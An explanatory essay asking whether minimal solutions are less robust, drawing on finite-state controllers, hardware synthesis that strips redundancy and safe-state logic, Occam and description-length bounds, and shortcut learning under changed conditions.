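# Are smaller solutions less robust? Minimal controllers, redundancy and unforeseen conditions

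## Size, robustness and redundancy: what the words mean

How small a solution is and how well it copes with change are separate properties, and the relationship between them matters in control engineering, software engineering, evolutionary biology and machine learning. The question arises whenever people choose the smallest solution that passes a fixed set of tests. On one view, that solution may break when conditions differ from the tests, because it contains only what it needs to pass them, and the parts that looked superfluous may be the ones that would have coped. On the opposing view, a small solution has no room to memorise its tests and must therefore capture the regularity behind them, while every extra part is one more thing that can fail or that an attacker can use.

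Both views use the everyday words "small", "robust" and "redundant", each of which has several technical meanings. It is easy to prove something about one meaning and then claim it for another.

### Controllers

A controller is a rule, program or network that maps a system's sensor readings and memory to its next action. A thermostat is a very simple controller that senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off.

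The main example here is the finite-state controller, which has a fixed, finite set of internal states that serve as its memory, and a set of rules. Each rule specifies a current state, a current observation, the action to take, and the next state. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) writes such a rule as (q, o, a, q′) and allows no two rules to share the same q and o, so at most one rule applies at a time.

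In 2009 Bonet, Palacios and Geffner, in *Automatic Derivation of Memoryless Policies and Finite-State Controllers Using Classical Planners*, gave an example small enough to hold in the head. A robot stands in a corridor of five cells. The leftmost cell carries the mark A and the rightmost the mark B, and the robot sees a mark only when it is in that cell. It starts in one of the two leftmost cells and has to reach B, then come back to A. Two states and four rules are enough:

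| State | Observation | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (outbound) | A | Right | q0 |
| q0 (outbound) | blank | Right | q0 |
| q0 (outbound) | B | Left | q1 |
| q1 (homebound) | blank | Left | q1 |

When the robot is back at A in state q1, no rule applies and the run ends. The controller needs memory because the robot must move Right from a blank cell on the way out and Left on the way back. A controller with a single state (a "memoryless" one) would have to make the same move both times.

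A controller solves a problem if every run it can produce from the permitted starting points reaches the goal. *Hierarchical Finite State Controllers for Generalized Planning* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2019) says that a controller solves a set of problems if it solves every one of them. A fixed test set is a set of problems, inputs or environments that someone uses to select a solution and that does not change during the search. The corridor's test set has two members, one for each starting cell. A minimal solution is the smallest solution, by a stated measure of size, that passes a given set of tests.

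### Measures of size

The stated measure in that definition matters because size can be measured in several ways. For a finite-state controller, the obvious measure is the number of states. Programmers tend to count the statements in a program. For a neural network, the usual measure is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The most general measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution down in a given language.

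Some measures of size convert into each other. According to *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026), a network that carries B bits of memory from one step to the next behaves like a finite-state controller with at most 2^B states, so ten bits of memory is equivalent to at most 1,024 states. Other measures can rank the same two networks differently. A network with 100 parameters of 32 bits each takes 3,200 bits to write down, and one with 300 parameters of 8 bits each takes 2,400, so the network with fewer parameters has the longer description.

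The same point holds in the corridor for two solutions that work quite differently. The controller above follows the marks. Another could ignore them and count its moves, going Right four times and then Left four times. Counting works from either starting cell because, in this model, a move against the end wall does nothing. As a finite-state controller, the counting solution takes five states, four to count the moves to the right and a fifth that selects Left from then on.

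If both are written as tables of rules, following the marks takes six cells, two states times three observations. Each cell is either empty or holds one of four pairs of action and next state, which makes five options per cell and a total of 6 × log₂ 5, or about 14 bits. Counting takes fifteen cells with eleven options each, or about 52 bits. If the language instead consists of commands such as "Right, 4 times", with one bit for the direction and three for the number, counting takes 8 bits, and following the marks is impossible to express because no command can refer to a mark.

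| Measure | Following the marks | Counting steps |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 5 |
| Bits, as a table of rules | about 14 | about 52 |
| Bits, as counted commands | no such program | 8 |

The solution that follows the marks has fewer states, but the one that counts can be written in less text in either language. If the second language also had a command of the form "Right, until B", both solutions would take two statements. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues describe a larger example of how size depends on the language. To visit every node of a branching tree, a plain list of actions must get longer as the number of nodes grows, whereas a program that can call itself on each branch needs only a few lines for a tree of any size. An ordinary finite-state controller cannot call itself, and the version without self-calls is considerably more complicated.

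### Smallest, 1-minimal and clean

A program is 1-minimal if removing any single statement makes it fail a test, but a smaller program that passes every test may still exist. For example, a temperature converter might add ten in one line and subtract ten three lines later. Deleting either line makes every answer wrong by ten, while deleting both keeps every answer right. A procedure that tries deletions one at a time will leave both lines in place and correctly report that the result is 1-minimal.

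"Minimal" also has a stricter sense. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a machine that reads binary digits three at a time and signals when the three are 010 or 110. The first version has seven states, one for each partial sequence plus a starting state. Since the first digit makes no difference, several states respond identically to everything that could follow, and merging those leaves four. The four-state machine gives the same output as the seven-state one on every input, including untested ones, so this kind of shrinking cannot reduce the ability to handle new inputs.

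Merging states that agree only on the tests can change how a controller behaves in other conditions. The same textbook describes a parking gate controller with four states: Down, Raising, Up and Lowering. If every car in the tests clears the gate before the next one arrives, three states are enough. Down and Up can be merged into a single resting state, because the controller always raises the gate when it detects a new car and lowers it when a car leaves. But if a second car arrives while the gate is still open, the three-state controller orders the open gate to rise, because it has the same state for open and closed and so must give the same command in both. A four-state controller can have a separate rule for the Up state that holds the gate where it is.

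The merged gate controller is smaller than the original but less clean, because its resting state does two jobs. People use "clean" to mean either that a solution has no unused parts or that each part has one job, and a small solution need not be clean in either sense. Small solutions can have unused parts too. The self-calling controller that Segovia-Aguas and colleagues generated automatically for the tree problem makes an unnecessary visit to a node on its last transition. Their method capped the number of states, and a surplus action adds no state. Conversely, a program with a separate, well-named routine for each task may be very clean but much longer than a tangled one that passes the same tests.

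### Robust to what?

Robustness to new conditions means continuing to work on inputs or in environments that were not in the fixed test set. Robustness to damage means continuing to work when parts of the solution change or disappear. Robustness to attack is a separate case because an attacker looks for the condition that causes failure. A controller that works in 999 of 1,000 new conditions is still vulnerable to an attacker who can find the remaining one.

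The two corridor solutions illustrate these distinctions. In a corridor of ten cells, the controller that follows the marks still works. Bonet and colleagues point out that it works for a corridor of any length, from any starting cell except B, and with noise added to the robot's movements. The counting solution turns round in the fifth or sixth cell and never reaches B. If a copy of the mark B is pasted in the third cell of the original corridor, the controller that follows the marks turns back there, but the counting solution still reaches the real B because it uses no observations. Deleting any one of the first controller's four rules makes it fail from at least one starting cell, and deleting either of the counting solution's commands makes it fail too.

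A result about one kind of robustness therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. Reducing the digit-reading machine from seven states to four doesn't change how it handles new inputs, but it does change how much damage a fault can do. If a fault makes the state for "11 so far" give the wrong output when a 0 arrives, the seven-state machine misses 110 but still catches 010. The four-state machine misses both, because it uses the same state for both sequences.

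Even "new conditions" covers two rather different situations. Gammelli and colleagues call finite-state machines brittle outside the situations that their designers foresaw, which looks like a contradiction of the corridor result. The changes to the corridor, though, only rearrange familiar observations: the robot still meets A, B and blank cells, and has a rule for each. The textbook is concerned with novel objects and unexpected sensor readings, for which a machine written by hand has no rule at all. (Its complaint is about hand-written machines in general, large ones included, so it is no evidence about minimal ones.)

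### Redundant parts

A part is redundant if removing it changes nothing on the fixed test set, so redundancy depends on the tests. The rule for seeing A on the way out is necessary when the robot's starting points include the first cell, but it would be redundant if the robot only ever started in the second, because it would never apply. Debloating, the automatic removal of code that a program's chosen uses do not appear to need, depends on the same kind of judgement.

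Whether a part is redundant also depends on the rest of the solution. With two identical keys, you can discard either one but not both, so it may not be safe to remove every part listed as redundant at once.

At least five different things fit the definition:

- Duplication is redundancy by identical copies of a part, like a second copy of the house key. Copies help if one goes missing. They share every weakness of the original, and if the landlord changes the lock both stop working.
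- Degeneracy is redundancy by different parts that do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. The stairs and the lift of a building both take people to the third floor. Only the stairs work in a power cut, and only the lift takes a wheelchair. The term comes from biology, where it describes, for example, distinct chemical pathways that can stand in for each other, and it implies nothing about decline.
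- Some safety checks never fire in testing. A fuse in a house with sound wiring does nothing, year after year, that anybody could observe, and a line of code that rejects impossible inputs does nothing on tests that contain only possible ones.
- Spare capacity is more of something than the tests call for, such as a fuel tank that holds ten times what the daily commute burns. There need not be a separate part to point at. The surplus is a matter of amount.
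- Plainly useless code has no effect under any conditions, tested or not. Its household equivalent is a light switch wired to nothing.

Removing any of these five changes no result on the fixed test set, so the results don't distinguish them. The fuse and the dead switch differ only in what happens when the wiring fails. If the test set includes no wiring fault, someone who prunes by test results alone will remove both.

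### The two claims

Distrust of small solutions rests on the claims that minimal solutions to fixed problems lack robustness to variation and that redundancy helps with unforeseen conditions. These claims need separate evidence. Testing the first requires comparing the smallest solution that passes the tests with larger ones that also pass, under conditions the tests left out. Testing the second requires removing a redundant part and checking whether the solution now fails under conditions nobody planned for. The first claim could hold while the second failed, for instance if most of the extra parts in larger solutions did nothing.

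## The argument, premise by premise

The case against minimal solutions rests on three premises:

1. A fixed test set leaves behaviour elsewhere undetermined. Many solutions pass the same tests and differ in every other situation.
2. A search for the smallest solution chooses among them by economy alone, so in untested situations the winner does whatever was cheapest to build.
3. Some of what the search discards would have handled those situations.

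The conclusion is that the minimal solution is less robust than a larger one that passes the same tests. "A larger one" can be read in two ways. The weak claim is that at least one larger solution is more robust, because minimising can delete protection that the tests never exercise. The strong claim is that larger solutions are more robust in general, so anyone worried about surprises should prefer them. The three premises are only about "some" discarded parts, so even if all are true, they support the weak claim without settling the strong one.

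### Three lamps in turn

A controller for three lamps is small enough to check completely. It has to light lamp 0, then lamp 1, then lamp 2, and start again. One standard design is a shift register, a row of flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each) in which every flip-flop passes its bit to its neighbour at each clock tick. The three flip-flops, Q0, Q1 and Q2, each drive one lamp. With a single 1 in the row, the states run 100, 010, 001 and back to 100.

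Q1 copies Q0 and Q2 copies Q1, so the only choice left is the input to Q0. That input must be 0 in states 100 and 010 and 1 in state 001, which are the values Q2 has in those states. The smallest design is therefore a wire from Q2 back to Q0, with no gate.

Three bits have eight possible states, and normal running visits three of them. The other five are illegal, and chip designers call such states "don't-care states", which *SecFSM* (2025) defines as the codes that a state register can hold but the design leaves unspecified. With the wire in place, none of the five leads back to the normal sequence. All lamps off (000) stays off, all lamps on (111) stays on, and the three states with two lamps lit follow one another in a repeating cycle.

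Now replace the wire with a gate that outputs NOT(Q0 OR Q1), which is 1 only when Q0 and Q1 are both 0. In the three legal states its output is the same as Q2, so nobody watching the lamps in normal running could tell the two designs apart. From the illegal states they behave very differently:

| Illegal state | With the wire | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | stays at 000 | 100 |
| 111 | stays at 111 | 011, then 001 |
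| 110 | 011, 101, 110 and so on | 011, then 001 |
| 011 | 101, 110, 011 and so on | 001 |
| 101 | 110, 011, 101 and so on | 010 |

The gate brings the controller back from all five within two ticks.

Illegal states occur in practice. *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2010, points out that cosmic rays and particles from a chip's own packaging can flip a stored bit even where background radiation is low. Any two legal states of the lamp controller differ in two bits, so a single flip always produces an illegal state. With the wire, all nine possible single flips, three in each legal state, leave the lamps wrong until somebody resets the controller.

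A circuit can also start in a state that nobody planned for. TU Graz's *FPGAs in space* (2023) describes the loss of WIRE, an infrared telescope that NASA launched in 1999. Its control logic needed a clock signal to reach a safe state, so it was in an undetermined state until the clock's crystal started, a delay the designers hadn't allowed for. The spacecraft ran out of hydrogen and could not carry out its mission. This is evidence that unlisted states matter, which is one part of the argument, but the account doesn't attribute the loss to minimisation.

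### How much the tests leave open

The premise that tests leave some behaviour unspecified is the safest of the three. In the lamp controller, each of the five illegal states could lead to any of the eight states, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 controllers that behave identically in normal operation. The premise fails only when the tests cover everything. According to the NRC, designers can completely test small circuits without memory, but a few tens of flip-flops may make complete testing practically impossible. Thirty flip-flops have more than a billion states, not counting the possible inputs.

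A controller can also have untested behaviour when all its rules are in use. Bereza, Lyashov and Blanco (2013), in *Finite State Machine Synthesis for Evolutionary Hardware*, used a genetic algorithm, a search that mutates and recombines candidate solutions, to find a controller for a simulated ant. The ant moves on a grid of 32 by 32 cells whose edges wrap round, and senses only whether there is food directly ahead. It has 200 moves to eat 89 pieces of food along a broken trail that never changes. The search minimised a weighted sum of the number of states and the number of moves, and found a seven-state controller that finishes in 190 moves. An earlier, hand-built controller with five states eats only 81 pieces in 200 moves and needs 314 moves to eat them all.

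The ant has seven states and two possible observations, so its rule table has fourteen entries. Even if the ant uses every entry on this trail, it uses them in a particular order, which would differ on another trail. The score does not reward doing well on other trails, and Bereza and colleagues report no tests on them.

The premise about economy needs more qualification, because few searches minimise only size. The ant's score counted moves as well as states, so the five-state controller lost. Chip-design software must also meet speed targets, and sometimes adds parts to do so.

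Minimizing a controller's size affects only the behavior that the requirements leave open. Suppose the lamp controller's specification said that the lamps must return to the normal sequence from any of the eight states. The wire would fail that specification. The smallest shift register to pass it would be the one with the NOT(Q0 OR Q1) gate, so the same search that removed the protection would now keep it.

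### Protection that design software removes

Digital hardware offers unusually direct evidence on whether the discarded parts would have helped. Engineers describe a circuit's behaviour in text, and a program called a synthesis tool turns the description into gates, removing whatever doesn't appear necessary for that behaviour.

Designers used to write in three copies of a register so that the copies could outvote a faulty one, but synthesis tools could remove the extra gates because they did not change the logic (EEJournal, 2012). ESA's *The use of reprogrammable FPGAs in space* likewise says that commercial synthesis tools aim to remove any redundancy in the logic, and points designers to a coding method that preserves the copies. (An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture.) The NRC links the same behaviour to problems in several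 projects, where tools caused an "unintended loss of redundancy". This shows that the problem occurs, but not how often.

Unused states pose a similar problem. The NRC warns that most synthesis tools ignore them and can produce a machine that gets stuck if it enters one unexpectedly. It advises specifying explicitly what the machine should do in every state and for every input.

Adding a rule for illegal states may not be enough. Intel, which makes the synthesis tool Quartus, explains that synthesis tools delete the logic for a default state if normal operation can't reach it. They also delete any signal that would have reported the illegal state, according to Intel's page on the corresponding setting. So a designer could add "in any other state, go to 100" to the lamp controller and get a chip without that rule.

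NASA Office of Logic Design's *Design Guidelines and Criteria for Space Flight Digital Electronics* explains a further problem with the description language, where a catch-all clause covers only the states that the designer has named. The flip-flops on the chip may have many other combinations of values, which the language cannot refer to.

The usual remedy is a "safe" setting. Intel's version adds logic that detects an illegal state and forces the machine into its reset state, ignoring any recovery behaviour the designer wrote. AMD's *FSM_SAFE_STATE* (2023) describes a similar setting, with an example much like the lamp controller. The machine is "one-hot", so exactly one of its bits should be 1 at any time, but it has ended up in state 0101. The setting returns it to a known good state on the next tick. Another option is to give the states codes that differ in enough bits for the circuit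 to correct a single flipped bit.

Some designers have built the protection by hand. Tech Briefs describes a fast one-hot machine with an added gate to detect illegal states. The design had to be manual because no synthesis tool at the time could produce an optimal one.

The best measurements come from *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022). It examines how many simultaneous faults an attacker would need to cause to push the controllers in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, into a forbidden state. The analysis uses the circuit produced by the synthesis tool, so it doesn't count any protection the tool had removed.

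One controller runs the chip's encryption. Its state codes differ from one another by at least three bits, and any other code sends it into an error state that it cannot leave. The lamp controller's designer wants that controller to resume, but on a security chip it is safer to stop in response to tampering. An attacker needed three simultaneous faults to skip a state. When Nasahl and colleagues turned on aggressive optimisation in Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, two faults were enough.

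In another case, a four-bit signal makes the chip erase its memory before it enters debugging mode. The code for "on" is 1001 and the code for "off" is 0110, so an attacker should have to flip four bits to suppress the command. But the two outer bits always match, and so do the two inner ones, so the synthesis tool built two registers instead of four. Two faults were then enough to turn "on" into "off". After the engineers marked the registers so that the tool would not change them, the attack needed four faults again.

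Both cases fit the argument closely. The extra registers change nothing in fault-free operation, so a tool that evaluates a circuit by its fault-free behaviour can remove them as unnecessary. But synthesis left much of the same chip's redundancy in place, including a duplicate random-number generator and a second copy of the processor, which repeats the first one's work so that the chip can compare the results. Skipping the checks that guard the debugging mode still took seven simultaneous faults.

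Because the result depends on the tool and its settings, designers have to inspect the finished circuit. *Understanding Tool Synthesis Behavior and Safe Finite State Machine Design* (2021), which compares the default behaviour of three tools, recommends analysing the protections after optimisation. *SCFI* (2022) gives a similar warning about duplicates of the logic that selects the next state. For critical machines, the NASA Office of Logic Design wants the analysis to include all 2ⁿ states of n flip-flops, even those that only a fault could produce. The NRC recommends testing with inputs that should never occur in normal use and deliberately changing the circuit's internal state. In effect, all of this advice enlarges the test set until the protection counts as necessary.

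### Whether larger designs are safer

The weak claim is therefore true of real chips as well as of the three lamps. The strong claim is much less well supported, as the lamp controller shows. If we replace the NOT(Q0 OR Q1) gate with one that outputs 1 whenever Q0 and Q1 are equal, the circuit still runs correctly in normal operation and still has one more gate than the smallest design. But 111 now stays at 111, and 110 leads to it, so two of the nine possible single flips leave all three lamps on permanently.

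A smaller circuit can also do better. It omits Q0 and uses a gate that outputs NOT(Q1 OR Q2) to both drive lamp 0 and feed Q1. Lamp 0 is then on whenever the other two are off, and the sequence runs as before. The two flip-flops have only one illegal state, 11, which leads on the next tick to 01, a state in the sequence. Since a flip-flop takes several gates to build, this circuit is smaller than three flip-flops and a wire.

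| Design | Flip-flops | Gates | Illegal states that never recover | Single flips that leave it stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire from Q2 | 3 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Q0 equal to Q1 | 3 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| NOT(Q0 OR Q1) | 3 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| NOT(Q1 OR Q2), without Q0 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 6 |

The wire is the smallest design only if the register must have three flip-flops. If the search can change that number, there is a smaller circuit that never gets stuck. However, four of this circuit's six possible single flips turn one legal state into another, so a lamp comes on out of turn and the circuit cannot detect the error. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes this trade-off for one-hot machines in general. They have more flip-flops for radiation to hit, which is why some design rules forbid them, but every single-bit error produces a detectable illegal state. A compact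 binary code that uses all its states has no illegal ones to get stuck in, but for the same reason it cannot detect a wrong transition without an extra checking circuit, which radiation can also upset.

A three-flip-flop controller always recovers if no illegal state leads back to itself, directly or through other illegal states. By a standard formula for counting trees, 3 × 8⁴ = 12,288 of the 32,768 possible controllers, or three in eight, meet this condition. The other 20,480 each have at least one illegal state from which they never recover. One of these is the wire, the smallest controller, and the other 20,479 are larger because each needs at least one gate.

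Minimisation did still do badly here. Only 5⁵ = 3,125 of the controllers, fewer than one in ten, recover from none of the five illegal states, and the wire is one of them. A designer who filled in the five states by rolling an eight-sided die would probably have ended up with something better. (Nobody designs circuits that way, so these proportions describe the space of possible designs and not the larger designs that engineers actually build.)

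In another small circuit, minimisation happens to do well. Take a counter that runs from 0 to 5 and starts again, and store the number in three bits A, B and C, with A worth four, B two and C one. The states for 6 and 7 are unused. If the designer treats them as don't-cares, the smallest logic of the usual and-or form is:

- A⁺ = BC + AC′
- B⁺ = A′B′C + BC′
- C⁺ = C′

Here A⁺ is the next value of A, letters side by side mean "and", the plus sign between terms means "or", and a prime means "not". Put 6 (110) into these formulas and they give 7 (111); put 7 in and they give 4 (100), which is part of the normal count. The counter recovers from both unused states although nobody asked it to and no gate is there for the purpose. Filling in the two states at random would have worked in 48 cases out of 64. (In general, the proportion that always recover equals the proportion of states that are legal,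 here six in eight.)

Extra logic can also introduce faults. Synthesis tools sometimes copy a flip-flop so that each copy has fewer gates to drive. The NASA Office of Logic Design warns that the copies may disagree after a stray bit flip, so that different parts of the circuit receive different values for the same bit. Even the "safe" settings sometimes produce far too many gates, or add a reset with tight timing that the designer can't see. Longer codes do not guarantee more protection. In OpenTitan's counter of state changes, the codes for 23 and 24 differ in three bits, but Nasahl and colleagues found that a single fault could stop the count from advancing because one gate influenced all three bits.

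The clearest counterexample to the strong claim comes from control software. In *On Model Based Synthesis of Embedded Control Software*, Alimguzhin, Mari and colleagues (2018) generated controllers for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to swing upright and keep there. Their existing method produced a controller that reaches the upright position in the fewest steps. With 12-bit sensor readings, that controller took up more than 8 megabytes, while their target microcontrollers have at most about half a megabyte. Their new method searches for large regions of positions and speeds where the same action works, and it produced a controller about 5% of the size.

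The smaller controller works from every starting state from which any controller could succeed. Alimguzhin and colleagues proved this for their method in general, under every disturbance their model allows. However, in the 8-bit to 10-bit versions, the smaller controller's average worst-case route to the goal was 1.8 to 2.3 times as long as the larger one's, although in a simulated 9-bit run it took only about a second longer. The pendulum also wobbled slightly more once upright.

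Shrinking the controller did not reduce its coverage, because the specification already required it to succeed from every state where success was possible. The reduction only involved choosing among actions that all led to the goal. The tolerance for disturbances also came from the specification. Alimguzhin and colleagues replaced the pendulum's exact equation of motion with upper and lower bounds and required the controller to handle everything in between, including small errors in the pendulum's parameters. Looser bounds make a suitable controller harder to find, but a controller that satisfies them is more robust.

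## When the shortest explanation is a shortcut and when it is the robust one

One argument for small solutions is that a short program is unlikely to fit a large amount of data by luck, because there are far fewer short programs than long ones. A long program can fit the data by storing the answers, since 10,000 yes-or-no answers take only 10,000 bits.

### What a perfect fit guarantees

To make the count exact, let H be a finite set of |H| candidate programs, chosen before seeing any data. Let m examples arrive independently from one source (a probability distribution). A program is bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of that source's cases wrong.

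1. A bad program gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad programs, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm).
3. Set that probability equal to a small number d and solve for ε. The answer is ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − d, every program in H that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / m on new cases from the same source.

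There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, so ln|H| is about 69. With 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, a 100-bit program that fits them all has an error rate of at most about 0.7%. The limit is about 7% for a 1,000-bit program. For a 10,000-bit program, which is long enough to store every answer, it is 69%, higher than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin. These are upper limits, so a long program that fits may still be excellent, but the fit alone is no reason to expect that.

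In practice, people rarely fix the length in advance. They try short programs first and stop when one fits. The result still holds if no program in the language is the beginning of another. We can then give each program of L bits a share d × 2^(−L) of the permitted failure probability. The shares add up to at most d, so the limit becomes (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m, which gives the same figures as before.

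The proof uses the number of programs but not their length. Any set of 2^100 programs gets the same guarantee, even if the programs are enormous, provided someone chose the set beforehand. Shortness helps because it is a convenient way to choose a small set. This doesn't imply that the world is simple. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* likewise argues that learning theory may explain why a preference for simplicity is useful but is unlikely to settle whether the world itself is simple.

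The guarantee also depends on later cases coming from the same source as the examples, because the first step of the proof uses one error rate for both. Suppose the 8-bit counting program succeeds in 1,000 random runs in the five-cell corridor. The limit on its error rate there is about 0.9%, but the program always fails in the ten-cell corridor.

Part of the guarantee still holds if new conditions only change how often familiar cases occur. If no case becomes more than ten times as common, an error rate of 0.7% can rise to at most 7%. The guarantee does not limit the error rate on cases that the original source never produced.

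Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, summarised in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives a more general reason to prefer short programs. It assigns shorter programs a higher prior probability, and the resulting predictor's total expected error over the whole sequence has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the data. The limit still holds when conditions change, since the change is part of the process. But it applies only to the total, so the errors may all come just after the change, when they matter most.

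Jha and colleagues use the theory to justify asking a language model for concise programs that predict what a person or robot will do next. Their method outperformed the alternatives by up to 50%. However, the alternatives were other kinds of model, such as a neural network that imitates behaviour directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Also, the agents in one of the two test environments were ten finite-state machines that the researchers wrote by hand, so short programs for their behaviour certainly existed.

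### Paying for the model and for its mistakes

So far a program has had to fit every example. Two-part description length allows mistakes but counts the information needed to correct them. Suppose you want to send a colleague the labels for photographs she already has. You first send a program that predicts the labels, then the extra information she needs to recover the actual ones. If the program gave the correct label a probability of 50%, that label takes one extra bit. At 90% it takes about 0.15 bits, and at 10% about 3.3 bits. The best program is the one that takes the fewest bits in total, including its corrections.

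Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out how the best program changes with the number of examples, N. Some of the correction cost comes from randomness in the labels that no program could predict. It is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits in program p and D(p) is the average number of excess bits per example. You pay the first cost once and the second for every example, so more data favours accuracy over brevity.

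Suppose that the task is to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. One candidate program looks for water in the background, which is a shortcut: a simple cue that predicts the right answer in training and stops doing so when conditions change. A second looks at the bird's beak and feet. A third works out where each photograph was taken from small details of the scene, and applies a separate rule for each site. With invented costs, the totals in bits are:

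| Examples | Shortcut: 20 + 0.30N | Robust rule: 200 + 0.05N | Site-specific rule: 2,000 + 0N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 205 | 2,000 |
| 720 | 236 | 236 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,520 | 450 | 2,000 |
| 36,000 | 10,820 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,020 | 5,200 | 2,000 |

The robust rule has the lowest total only between 720 and 36,000 examples. The shortcut has the lowest total below that range because it is short, and the site-specific rule does above it because it is more accurate on the training sites, although it may be useless at a new one. Each crossover is the difference in program length divided by the difference in excess bits per example, which gives 180 / 0.25 = 720 for the first and 1,800 / 0.05 = 36,000 for the second.

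If the shortcut needed only 0.055 excess bits per example instead of 0.30, all three programs would tie at 36,000 examples, and the robust rule would never be the only shortest explanation. If the photographs were more varied, with more water birds on land, the shortcut's excess would grow and the robust rule would overtake it with fewer examples. At an excess of 0.50 bits, the first crossover would fall to 400 examples.

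A search that requires a perfect score has no such window. If the excess bits in this example come from actual mistakes on the training photographs, the shortcut and the robust rule both fail, and the smallest program that passes is the site-specific one, which is the longest of the three candidates. Relaxing the requirement could produce a program that is both smaller and more robust.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

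Marty and colleagues tested their analysis on images of handwritten digits. A small neural network had to decide whether each digit was below 5. The images came from two environments. In one, images labelled "low" were green and the others red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, three-quarters of the images came from one environment, so a shortcut based on colour alone was right 75% of the time. The robust rule, based on the digit's shape, was always right but harder to learn.

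The second experiment corresponds to the upper end of the window. The two environments were equally common, which made colour alone useless, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy. Each image also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, one of 50 random patterns belonging to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour without error, because the colour followed the label even when the label had been flipped. That rule would fail in a third environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

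To predict when the network would switch rules, Marty and colleagues measured the length of each rule. They trained networks on more and more examples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess prediction error before each network reached its final accuracy. On this measure, a rule is short if the network can learn it from few examples. They then trained new networks on samples of the full data of many different sizes, and scrambled one feature at a time in the test images to find which feature the networks relied on most.

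The predicted and observed switching points agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations tested. The network switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and it took more data to abandon shape when there were more watermarks. In the second experiment, the network's reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, so additional data eventually made it depend on the less robust rule. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts because a network can rely partly on each feature.

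This supports the trade-off, but the evidence comes only from a network with two hidden layers, trained on tiny images whose features the researchers had deliberately made separable. The measure of length is also specific to the learner. How quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are available, but this does not show that the network found the shortest program in any general language. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on diverse data could make robust rules easier to learn, but these experiments didn't test that.

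Their results help with an older disagreement about simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions. In 2018 Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that this bias explains why deep networks generalise. Shah and colleagues took the opposite side in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), one of several papers that Marty and colleagues cite for the link between simplicity and shortcuts. To counter the bias, Teney and colleagues trained a diverse set of models in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2022) and found that some coped better with changed conditions. In 2023 Vasudeva and colleagues proposed another way to reduce the bias, while Mingard and colleagues returned to its benefits in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025).

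The two sides were largely discussing different tests, since the benefits concerned new examples from the training distribution and the harm concerned changed conditions. In the watermark experiment, simplicity bias helps under changed conditions too, because the shortcut is more complicated than the robust rule.

### Simple models for a changing world

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues for deliberately simple models wherever the rules change over time, as in medicine, finance and policy. Lukas says large models do well at protein folding and board games because the laws of physics and the rules of chess stay the same. In a changing field, large models use their extra capacity to fit patterns that will not last, and data become outdated before anyone can collect enough of them.

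This fits the upper end of the window, where the danger is an elaborate rule tied to past conditions, but it helps less at the lower end. Lukas mentions diagnostic models for COVID-19 that had learned to respond to the word "portable" on X-ray images. These models were large, but the cue is very simple, at least for a model that can already recognise printed words. Limiting the model's complexity might well leave that rule in place and remove the medically useful one.

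The evidence is weaker than the argument. In a simulation, Lukas increased a model's capacity by adding features, and its accuracy fell when conditions were unstable. But the added features were spurious by design, so the simulation shows what happens when extra capacity is harmful, not how often it is.

Lukas also re-analysed two sets of real records, measuring performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On consumer loans, a large neural network scored 0.720 in training, but its score fell by 0.039 on later loans. A mid-sized model's score fell by 0.020, and the score of a simple formula with eight features rose by 0.020.

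The second set covered 68,546 stays in intensive care. The score of a neural network that predicted deaths fell from 0.954 in training to 0.760 on later patients, while a simple formula's score went from 0.733 to 0.739 after dipping to 0.716. Lukas counts this as a win for the formula because its score changed less. Yet the network's worst score, 0.740, was higher than the formula's best. By Lukas's criterion, a model that guessed at random would beat both, because its score would stay the same. Some of the network's drop may also be ordinary overfitting, which would have appeared even if conditions had not changed.

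In both cases, experts had chosen the features for the simple formula. They may have picked features they expected to stay relevant, in which case the stability would be due to their knowledge, not the formula's size.

Lukas scored 15 fields on five indicators, such as whether the rules change and how much data there is, and compared the recommended type of model with the one that had done better in published work. The two matched in 13 fields, including 8 of the 10 classed as changing. Complex models did better in the other two fields. Lukas discounts one of these results, on psychiatric readmission, because the model had learned from administrative details such as when nurses changed shifts. Lukas calls the synthesis exploratory, and chose the fields to cover a range of conditions, so they are not a representative sample.

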